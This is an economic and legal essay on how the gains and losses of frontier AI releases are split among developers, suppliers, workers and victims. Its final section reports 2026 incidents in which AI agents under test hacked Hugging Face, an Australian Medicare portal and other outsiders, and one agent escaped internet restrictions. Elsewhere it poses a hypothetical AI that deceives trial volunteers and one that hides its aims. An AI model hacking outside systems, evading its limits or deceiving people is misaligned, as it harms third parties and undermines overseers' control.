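| Kind of source | press reports | company filing |

OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss leaves out the shares it gives staff as pay, while Anthropic's $567 million loss includes such pay, though news reports have compared the two figures directly. OpenAI's stock pay came to $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to people quoted in a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Chinese financial site 金融界 summarises in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Nolan explains in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic's adjusted profit also leaves out $2 billion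 of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity.

OpenAI's figures warrant some caution. In October the company reported about $50 billion in annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that this was $20 billion less than the figure OpenAI had given investors a month earlier.

Anthropic lost about $104 billion on paper in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, loans that investors can exchange for shares, and had little to do with running the business. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed these investors. Accounting rules record that increase as a loss for Anthropic, although the investors gained from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files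 Its S-1*, considers the company profitable and notes that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year.

By Nordhaus's definition, the value OpenAI has captured so far is negative, because it has not recovered its costs. But a large part of those costs goes into models that it hopes to sell later, and neither company's published results separate the cost of running an existing model from the cost of developing the next one. OpenAI could lose $10.9 billion in a quarter and still be worse off if it stopped selling ChatGPT. Its staff also received $2.6 billion in shares that quarter. Stock pay is a cost to the other shareholders, but it counts towards the developer's share of the benefits if that share includes what people inside the company gain.

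### Chip makers, cloud companies and customers

Anthropic pays much of its revenue to computing suppliers. It spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion of revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) and $10 billion of $17 billion in the third (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*), an increase from 48% to 59%. Anthropic attributed the rise to capacity bought at short notice, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. This premium suggests that some of the gain from AI is going to the owners of scarce data centres and chips. It is unclear how much of the money they keep as profit, because they have to pay for electricity, buildings and equipment.

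Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, under contracts running as far as 2045. Tully examined seven of the largest, worth $630 billion, and found that the company could not cancel 70 percent of that amount. These commitments reduce Anthropic's profit but not its gain from a release, because it owes the money whether or not it releases a model. If anything, they make delay harder to bear, because Anthropic would have to keep paying without revenue from the new model.

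Suppliers look even better off relative to their exposure to harm, because Saeri and colleagues' panel rated them the least vulnerable group. Some suppliers also own shares in developers. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it went public. Suppliers, rather than developers, may therefore gain the most from release relative to the risk they bear, although they do not normally decide when to release a model.

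Competition passes some of the value on to customers. Anthropic says that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, roughly 5 percent of its second-quarter revenue. In October OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine office work, at half the price of two others in its range. Nordhaus described this erosion, and it is happening while both companies are still spending heavily to get ahead.

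### Employers and workers

When the customer is an employer, part of its saving may be a worker's lost wages. For example, a company might pay $10,000 a year for an AI system to do work that an employee used to do for $50,000. The company saves $40,000 a year. The developer spends $6,000 on computing and keeps $4,000. If the employee finds another job at $35,000, she loses $15,000 a year.

The company and the developer together gain $44,000, of which the developer keeps 9 percent. Subtracting the employee's loss leaves society a net gain of $29,000, and the developer's $4,000 is 14 percent of that. If she never finds another job and puts no value on her free time, her loss of $50,000 exceeds the other two's combined gain, and society has spent $6,000 on computing to get work it was already getting. Estimates of AI's benefits that count employers' savings but ignore lost wages will overstate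 the total and understate the developer's share of it.

Workers are getting a smaller share of American income, but national figures don't show that AI is responsible. In the second quarter of 2026, workers' share of national income, known as the labour share, fell to 52.8 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947, and profit margins reached a record high. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports both figures. It also reports the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, that the productivity gains behind them largely came before the AI boom and owe more to a decade of ordinary automation, investment and restraint in hiring.

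Daco expects AI to concentrate gains further, at least at first. He compares it with the 1990s, when a handful of technology companies profited early, and then cheaper software spread through the economy and wages rose. AI may follow the same course, but it differs in how much equipment it needs. Net imports of the large computers used as AI servers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year up to 2023. American companies' spending on these machines adds to investment, but much of the money goes to manufacturers abroad, and very little reaches American workers as wages.

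### A small share and a few large fortunes

Developers divide their share of the benefits, whatever its size, among very few people. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six other co-founders together own about 10 percent of the company. At that price their holdings were worth nearly $150 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), or an average of about $21 billion each. By comparison, the average American user in the Stanford study gained about $1,500 a year, and the median user about $140.

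Anthropic's employees have done very well too. It had about 5,300 of them at the end of September, so the $2 billion charge for matching their charitable donations amounts to roughly $377,000 per employee in a single quarter. (The average says nothing about how many of them gave, of course.)

These fortunes depend on investors' forecasts of future profits. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly $1.25 trillion more than investors had put into it. If that excess represents future profits above a normal return, and Anthropic keeps only Nordhaus's 2.2 percent of the gains from its work, those gains would have to be worth $57 trillion, nearly twice the annual output of the United States. Investors probably either expect Anthropic to keep a much larger share or are paying too much.

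Investors have paid too much for technology shares before. Nordhaus calculated that the nearly $6 trillion rise in technology shares in the late 1990s made sense only if the companies could keep at least half of the gains from their innovations. If they kept 7 percent, the innovations justified a rise of about $410 billion.

However, the founders' wealth can influence a decision whether or not it is justified in this sense. If postponing a model lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 percent, the average co-founder would lose more than $200 million, whether the company keeps 2 percent or 40 percent of the value it creates.

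## How law, insolvency and insurance limit what developers pay

We need the developer's share of the losses, *h*, to tell whether its risks match gains on this scale. When outsiders are harmed, *h* depends mainly on whether the victims can make the developer pay.

In the earlier hospital example, an AI model exceeded its permissions and disabled the hospital's records. Suppose a patient there received a drug she was allergic to because nobody could open her file. She has no contract with the developer, so she has to rely on tort law, which covers wrongs even between strangers.

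### From injury to payment

In the United States, her main route is a negligence claim, where she must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts interpret reasonable care narrowly. If a driver hits someone, a court considers whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether his trip was worth the danger to other road users. Releasing a system is like deciding to make the trip, so a developer that ran the standard tests and installed the standard safeguards would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unreliable. Negligence law therefore gives developers a reason to take well-known precautions, but little reason to hold back a dangerous system once they have taken them.

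Even if the patient proves carelessness, she must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented her injury. The hospital, its software supplier and the developer can all blame one another, and they hold most of the evidence. A case is harder to win if someone misused the model. Weil gives the example of a criminal who bypasses a model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. The criminal is plainly at fault, but victims may never find him or his money. For some harms, such as the spread of misinformation, Weil thinks nobody would be entitled to sue.

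Even if she wins, she may struggle to enforce the judgment abroad when the developer has few assets in her country. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's liability rulings. The developer may also be bankrupt. In the very worst cases, there would be no functioning court, or nobody left to sue.

These obstacles reduce *h* even for a rich company. If victims had a 50% chance of proving fault, then a 50% chance of proving causation, and then an 80% chance of collecting, the developer would expect to pay 20 cents for each dollar of harm.

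### What European law changes

A new European Union directive on product liability removes several of these obstacles for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the developer refuses to disclose evidence, a court can presume the defect. A hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the hacker exploited a vulnerability in the product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

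Some of the difficulty remains because the product must be "defective". Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer can argue that nobody is entitled to expect a general-purpose model never to fail. Systems on the market before the deadline stay under the 1985 rules.

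Only natural persons can claim under this directive, so the patient could recover for her injury, but the hospital could not recover the cost of restoring its records. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. Much of the damage from a large cyberattack would be lost business, which the directive would leave the victims to bear.

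The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Lawmakers in the Parliament were split in October over bringing liability rules back, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Italy has gone ahead alone. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, under which courts presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise, and victims can claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer.

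### American bills to widen liability, and one to remove it

Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*), so Americans harmed by AI depend on existing law. Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post, probably does not protect companies whose own models produce the content. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, note that people were already suing AI companies for defamation and wrongful death, and that one case had settled.

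An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded frontier developers from liability if their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did more than $1 billion of property damage, even by helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. A developer would have lost this protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had not published a safety plan. A developer that had published a plan and was careless but not reckless would therefore have owed compensation for $900 million of property damage but nothing for $1.1 billion. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

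OpenAI argued that the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. The second claim has some merit, because a firm that keeps a small share of the benefits and pays for all the harm will hold back some systems worth releasing. But the bill would remove the threat of damages for the same disasters that firms already underweight because their limited assets cap what they can pay. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Munis, said that the law does not usually require proof of fault, let alone recklessness, for highly dangerous activities. The bill was in a state senate committee in April 2026 with a deadline of 24 April, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Experts told Munis that it was unlikely to pass.

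Most of the federal proposals would make it easier to sue:

- The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would let individuals bring federal product liability claims against developers, including claims of strict liability, as Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would also allow claims for financial loss, which the European directive leaves out. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) adds that victims of a "manifestly unreasonable" design would not have to prove that a better one existed.
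- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act concentrates on third parties like the patient, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business leaders' group is urging them to adopt AI liability rules. It is unclear whether they will, and President Trump opposes further regulation.

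### When the developer cannot pay

None of these laws can make a company pay more than it has. A firm is judgment-proof if the harm it causes exceeds its assets and insurance, which leaves its victims partly unpaid. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains that a firm that can foresee this has less reason to prevent the harm or to insure against it.

Suppose an accident would do $100 million of damage, and a precaution costing $1 million would cut its probability from 3 percent to 1 percent. The precaution would reduce the expected damage to society by $2 million. But a firm with only $40 million to lose would reduce its own expected loss by only $800,000, so under strict liability it would not take the precaution.

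The same firm may be more careful under a negligence rule. Without the precaution, it has a 3 percent chance of losing $40 million, an expected loss of $1.2 million. With the precaution, it owes nothing even if the accident happens, so it is better off spending the $1 million. This is an argument against strict liability for firms with few assets, but it works only if courts know which precautions were worth taking. Weil doubts that courts could know this for frontier AI, where researchers are still trying to work out the best practices.

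The firm won't buy full insurance voluntarily either. Without the precaution, fairly priced cover would cost $3 million but save the firm an expected loss of only $1.2 million, because most of the payout would go to people whom the firm would otherwise have left unpaid. If the law required full cover and the insurer could check for the precaution, taking it would cut the premium from $3 million to $1 million, so the firm would gladly pay for the precaution. If the insurer could not check, the firm would have no financial reason to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard.

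In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) judged that a sudden $20 billion liability was extremely unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, but could quite plausibly bankrupt many start-ups. He placed OpenAI and Anthropic in between, because they might have been able to raise the money from investors. His figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale in November 2026, so it could probably pay such a claim. OpenAI, which lost $10.9 billion in a single quarter, would depend more on its investors' willingness to keep funding it.

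A company's market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because it would fall sharply after a disaster. In an American bankruptcy, people with damages claims also generally rank behind secured lenders and alongside ordinary suppliers, and Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to suppliers of computing. If a bankrupt developer had $50 billion left for suppliers and victims, and owed suppliers $150 billion and victims $100 billion, both groups would get 20 cents on the dollar.

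### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes two changes to address these problems. First, courts would treat creating powerful, poorly understood AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Developers would then pay for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, however careful they had been. Unlike negligence law, this would give them a reason to withhold a system when the best available safeguards were not good enough.

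Strict liability still has no effect on harm beyond what a developer and its insurers can pay. His second proposal is to charge for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an uninsurable one, courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. This shows that the system deceives people in ways its makers did not intend, and a more capable system might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

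The sums depend on how often such near misses occur. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, each award needs to cover only a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost. If $20 billion is available to pay each award, the developer could in effect be held liable for a catastrophe costing up to $20 trillion. With ten near misses per catastrophe, that limit falls to $200 billion. Weil accepts that his proposal would then fail to deter the most extreme risks, and that governments might need to approve systems before release.

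That concession may matter most for the most dangerous systems. A system capable of hiding its aims until it could do great harm would produce few near misses, so its developer would face few awards. Courts would also have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that never happened. Another obstacle is the US Supreme Court's statement in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the drug trial's victims received $10 million in compensation, that guideline would suggest a maximum punitive award of about $90 million.

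In response to the worry about innovation, Weil argues that liability would slow developers down only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits, which is when society should want them to slow down. But a developer that pays for all the harm and keeps only a small share of the benefits will slow down much sooner. Weil expects customers to cover some of the cost through higher prices, which would help, but most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. This objection is weaker when a company's main gain from a release is the customers it takes from a rival.

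Punitive damages would also do little for people hurt by a catastrophe. The money would go to the victims of the near miss, leaving the developer with less to pay anyone else.

### What insurers cover

Insurance can add to the money available for victims, and an insurer may make its customers safer by inspecting them, charging risky ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the subject, studied when these benefits outweigh moral hazard.

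He reports that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents that had happened by 2025, such as a chatbot giving false information. But few policies mentioned AI explicitly, and insurers were starting to write exclusions for it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. If many insurers adopt such wording, even small harms could become uninsured.

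Most catastrophes are already uninsured. Trout thinks developers' policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit the payment for a single error. In his example, a data breach affects 100,000 customers, who file 50 lawsuits. The lawsuits count as one claim because they all arise from the same breach, so a policy with a $5 million limit per claim pays at most $5 million in total.

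Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance. All American property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion of surplus, the capital that backs their policies. Compulsory cover of $20 billion would multiply the money at stake by five for a start-up with $5 billion, but it would lower the risk limit only from 1 percent to 0.96 percent for the earlier firm with $500 billion in assets.

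For this reason Trout thinks the main value of insurance for the largest developers is in countering the race for market share, underinvestment in safety research and founders' overconfidence, rather than in making them able to pay. An insurer could do this by charging a developer a premium this year for the risk of a remote disaster. Trout recommends requiring the few major developers to insure against catastrophes whose victims are not customers, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that they would own jointly. Each developer would then have money at stake in the others' safety. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that it alone owns, because this would not transfer the risk to anyone else.

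Such an insurer would have very few past accidents from which to calculate premiums. Trout also reviews evidence from critics of this approach, who have found insurers in other industries underpricing risk to win business and rewarding companies for superficial compliance. His proposal depends on the new insurer avoiding these failures.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear power has had a compulsory scheme of this kind for decades. In many countries the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without proof of fault, up to a fixed amount, and victims cannot sue its suppliers. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 has much the same effect. It makes the operator's insurance cover anyone who is liable and restricts the defences available after a serious accident. Each site has about $500 million of private insurance. If this runs out, every reactor operator in the country must contribute,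 which brings the total to roughly $16 billion.

Above that amount, the industry owes nothing more, so it would pay 1.6 percent of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster. The Act commits Congress to considering further compensation but does not guarantee any. Taxpayers bear whatever losses Congress agrees to cover, and victims bear the rest.

Abolishing the cap would not necessarily change who pays. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but after the Fukushima accident in 2011 the operator, TEPCO, needed government financing to pay the compensation. TEPCO and other nuclear companies are paying the money back over many years.

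Trout has argued for strict, capped and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic AI accidents. Strict liability would mean the injured patient did not have to prove fault, and exclusive liability would mean she knew whom to sue. Suppliers of chips and computing, already the best-protected group, would be even better protected. Weil accepts that a cap helps to organise compensation, but rejects it because it weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe. He thinks a cap is more defensible for nuclear power than for AI, because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but do not know how to make AI safe. For disasters too large for commercial insurers, Trout proposes that the government provide the cover and charge developers a premium based on the risk. Like the advance tax in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, this would make developers pay before anything went wrong, but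 it would require a credible estimate of the risk.

Weil also blames Price-Anderson and the safety rules that accompanied it for almost entirely stifling nuclear power, which he says has proved much safer than coal or gas. If he is right, the public largely lost a safer source of power because its dangers were overestimated, and the liability cap did not prevent that loss.

### Fines, prison and reputation

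A fine can make a developer more careful, but it gives the patient nothing because the money goes to the state. A House draft of June 2026 provided for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day against large developers that broke its safety rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The government could impose these penalties before anyone was hurt, and would not have to prove that the violation caused an injury. But the amounts are small for the largest companies. The maximum penalty for one violation lasting a full year would be $365 million, about two days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

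Executives cannot escape prison by letting the company go bankrupt. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers criminally as well as civilly liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards on an AI agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* quotes Murphy saying that company heads must develop responsibly "or face prison time". Prosecutors would still have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, so the bill would have little effect on a developer that took every reasonable precaution but released a dangerous system.

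Companies also fear losing customers, staff and investors. Trout criticises the standard judgment-proof model for counting only a firm's present assets and ignoring future profits and anything else its leaders might value. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. However, he finds that market pressure protects customers better than it protects outsiders, and deters small accidents better than rare disasters. An AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company responsible would bear only part of that loss. Managers who expect to leave within a few years also have little reason to spend money preventing a disaster that probably won't happen before then.

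Reputation can still be a stronger deterrent than the law for accidents that a company would survive. If a $1 billion accident cut the value of Anthropic's shares to 5 percent below the offer price, shareholders would lose about $75 billion, and the company might be more cautious about such accidents than the public would want. But shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, which is about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. That is 15 percent of the harm from a $10 trillion disaster and 1.5 percent of the harm from a $100 trillion one.

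## Who bore the losses in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems broke into the computers of several organisations that had no part in building or testing those systems. The losses were tiny compared with a $10 trillion disaster, but real outsiders bore them. Most of the incidents happened during testing or training rather than after a public release, so they are not strictly missed dangers. But the mistake was similar, in that someone wrongly judged an activity safe enough to go ahead and other people suffered as a result.

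### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems to find answers to the test. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents took control of some of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Customers lost little. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests.

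According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens, which passed some of the work on to them. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for its test, but safeguards on leading commercial models blocked Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the attack, because their requests contained real attack commands. They had to use a model they could run on their own machines.

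Hugging Face discovered the break-in without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July, not knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Its staff did not find evidence that their agents were involved until 20 July, and they told Hugging Face that day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that they had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents taking the same test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After a more serious alert on 5 July, OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests two days later. A longer halt would have delayed OpenAI's research but might have spared Hugging Face the attack.

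Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He asked OpenAI to publish a full record of the agents' actions and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. OpenAI did help with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted cyber defenders. No payment had become public by early December. Delangue wanted the computing power for the whole Hugging Face community, so the $100 million isn't an estimate of the damage.

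Hugging Face's owners still did well after the attack. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia agreed in September to buy the company for about $13 billion, up from the $7 billion valuation in an investment offer the year before. The attack didn't ruin the business, but nobody knows what Nvidia would have paid without it.

The agents also affected other outsiders. In an update to its public disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, two of them to relay or store material. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of wider harm to those services. JFrog, a software company, had to repair previously unknown flaws that the agents had exploited in one of its products. The repairs presumably made JFrog's other customers safer, so the incident also had some benefits for outsiders.

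### The Medicare portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past agent activity, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email. These dates come from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

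OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or other personal information. The main loss was public servants' time, because they had to confirm and repair the flaw, staff a taskforce and carry out a review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack minor. It could have been worse, since the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another government body.

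| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| OpenAI knew of its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from break-in to notice | 7 days | 83 days |
| Main cost to the victim | Repairs, investigation, stolen code | Repairs, investigation, official review |
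| Publicly known payment | None | None |

Services Australia might never have learned of the break-in if OpenAI had not reviewed its records. A victim who doesn't know about a break-in can't claim compensation or fix the flaw that allowed it.

White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon said staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter, which he admitted was not enough. He said OpenAI had since told the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*.

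Albanese said in September that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). But HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences, that the agent broke no current law, and that police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, which would apply to future incidents and include a new regulator, compulsory reporting and a possible offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

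### Three organisations and a volunteer

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The public therefore learned of the earliest test about three months after it took place. Dave Orr, who is responsible for safeguards at Anthropic, told the Sydney hearing that the company had since searched hundreds of millions of interaction records for break-ins at Australian government services and found none.

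In another incident, a volunteer who maintains open-source software became a target during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The volunteer is in a weaker position than Hugging Face, which has a security team and a chief executive whom journalists quote. A volunteer's lost time doesn't appear in any company's accounts, and suing over it would usually cost more than it could recover. It is also less obvious who should pay when a public institute tests a company's model, because each can say the other is responsible. No payment to the volunteer or to the three organisations is publicly known.

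### What the incidents cost the developers

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI rebuilt parts of its research systems and accepted stricter controls that slowed its research. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI had never intended to release that model, so stopping it set back the company's research rather than its sales.

Further pauses followed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt in August to some of the training that prepares its latest models for customers. Its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI again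 paused training of its most capable models. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected this escape within minutes but let the training continue for another two hours.

Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* points out that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only days after the Australian break-ins became public. Whether or not this was a false alarm, the lost sales should not all be counted as a cost of the incidents. OpenAI had worrying test results for that model in particular, and the incidents may only have made it more willing to act on them.

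The pauses alone may well have cost OpenAI more than the attack cost Hugging Face. OpenAI spent about $21 billion between July and September, excluding stock pay. If the disruption wasted 0.5 percent of that, it cost about $100 million, as much as Delangue asked for. A developer's loss share, *h*, can therefore exceed 100 percent in a small accident if we count all the developer's losses, not only its payments to victims. However, OpenAI's losses from the pauses do not compensate Hugging Face.

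There is little sign that OpenAI's customers left. Press reports put its revenue growth for the quarter at nearly 50 percent.

### Lawsuits that would not pay the victims

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit organisation in New York, filed the first lawsuit over the attack. It sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, arguing that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The group wants a court order against unauthorised access to other people's computers and does not seek damages, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. The group relies partly on a Californian law that bars companies from arguing in their defence that their AI acted on its own. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

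A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

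According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted 80 violations by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The court could count far more violations, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a separate one. The claim for profits is harder to assess because a research model that OpenAI never sold earned nothing directly. California would have to show that weak safeguards increased profits elsewhere.

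No court has ruled on these allegations. Even if California wins everything it has asked for, Hugging Face may receive nothing, because its loss of repositories didn't result from a purchase that OpenAI could refund.

These cases also expose a gap in Weil's proposal to award punitive damages for near misses. An attack by hundreds of cooperating agents on a company's live systems plausibly counts as a near miss. But a court can add punitive damages only if a victim claims compensation, and Hugging Face, the main victim, chose to ask for help instead. It needs good relations with AI developers, and its losses were small enough to absorb. If other victims of near misses reason the same way, developers will face fewer punitive awards than Weil's calculations require.

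### How much of the record is missing

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the developers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had admitted at least 80 losses of control to investigators but had made only 27 public by the time he sued. Many of the 80 or more may have harmed nobody outside the company. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, disclosure in Australia is still voluntary, although OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

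Outside investigators have had limited access. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026), who took part. That excludes the warning signs in June and the week after the attack, when Hugging Face was still working out what had happened. METR mainly studied the agents' behaviour, so its work does little to establish what the victims lost. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, and that these could take weeks or months.

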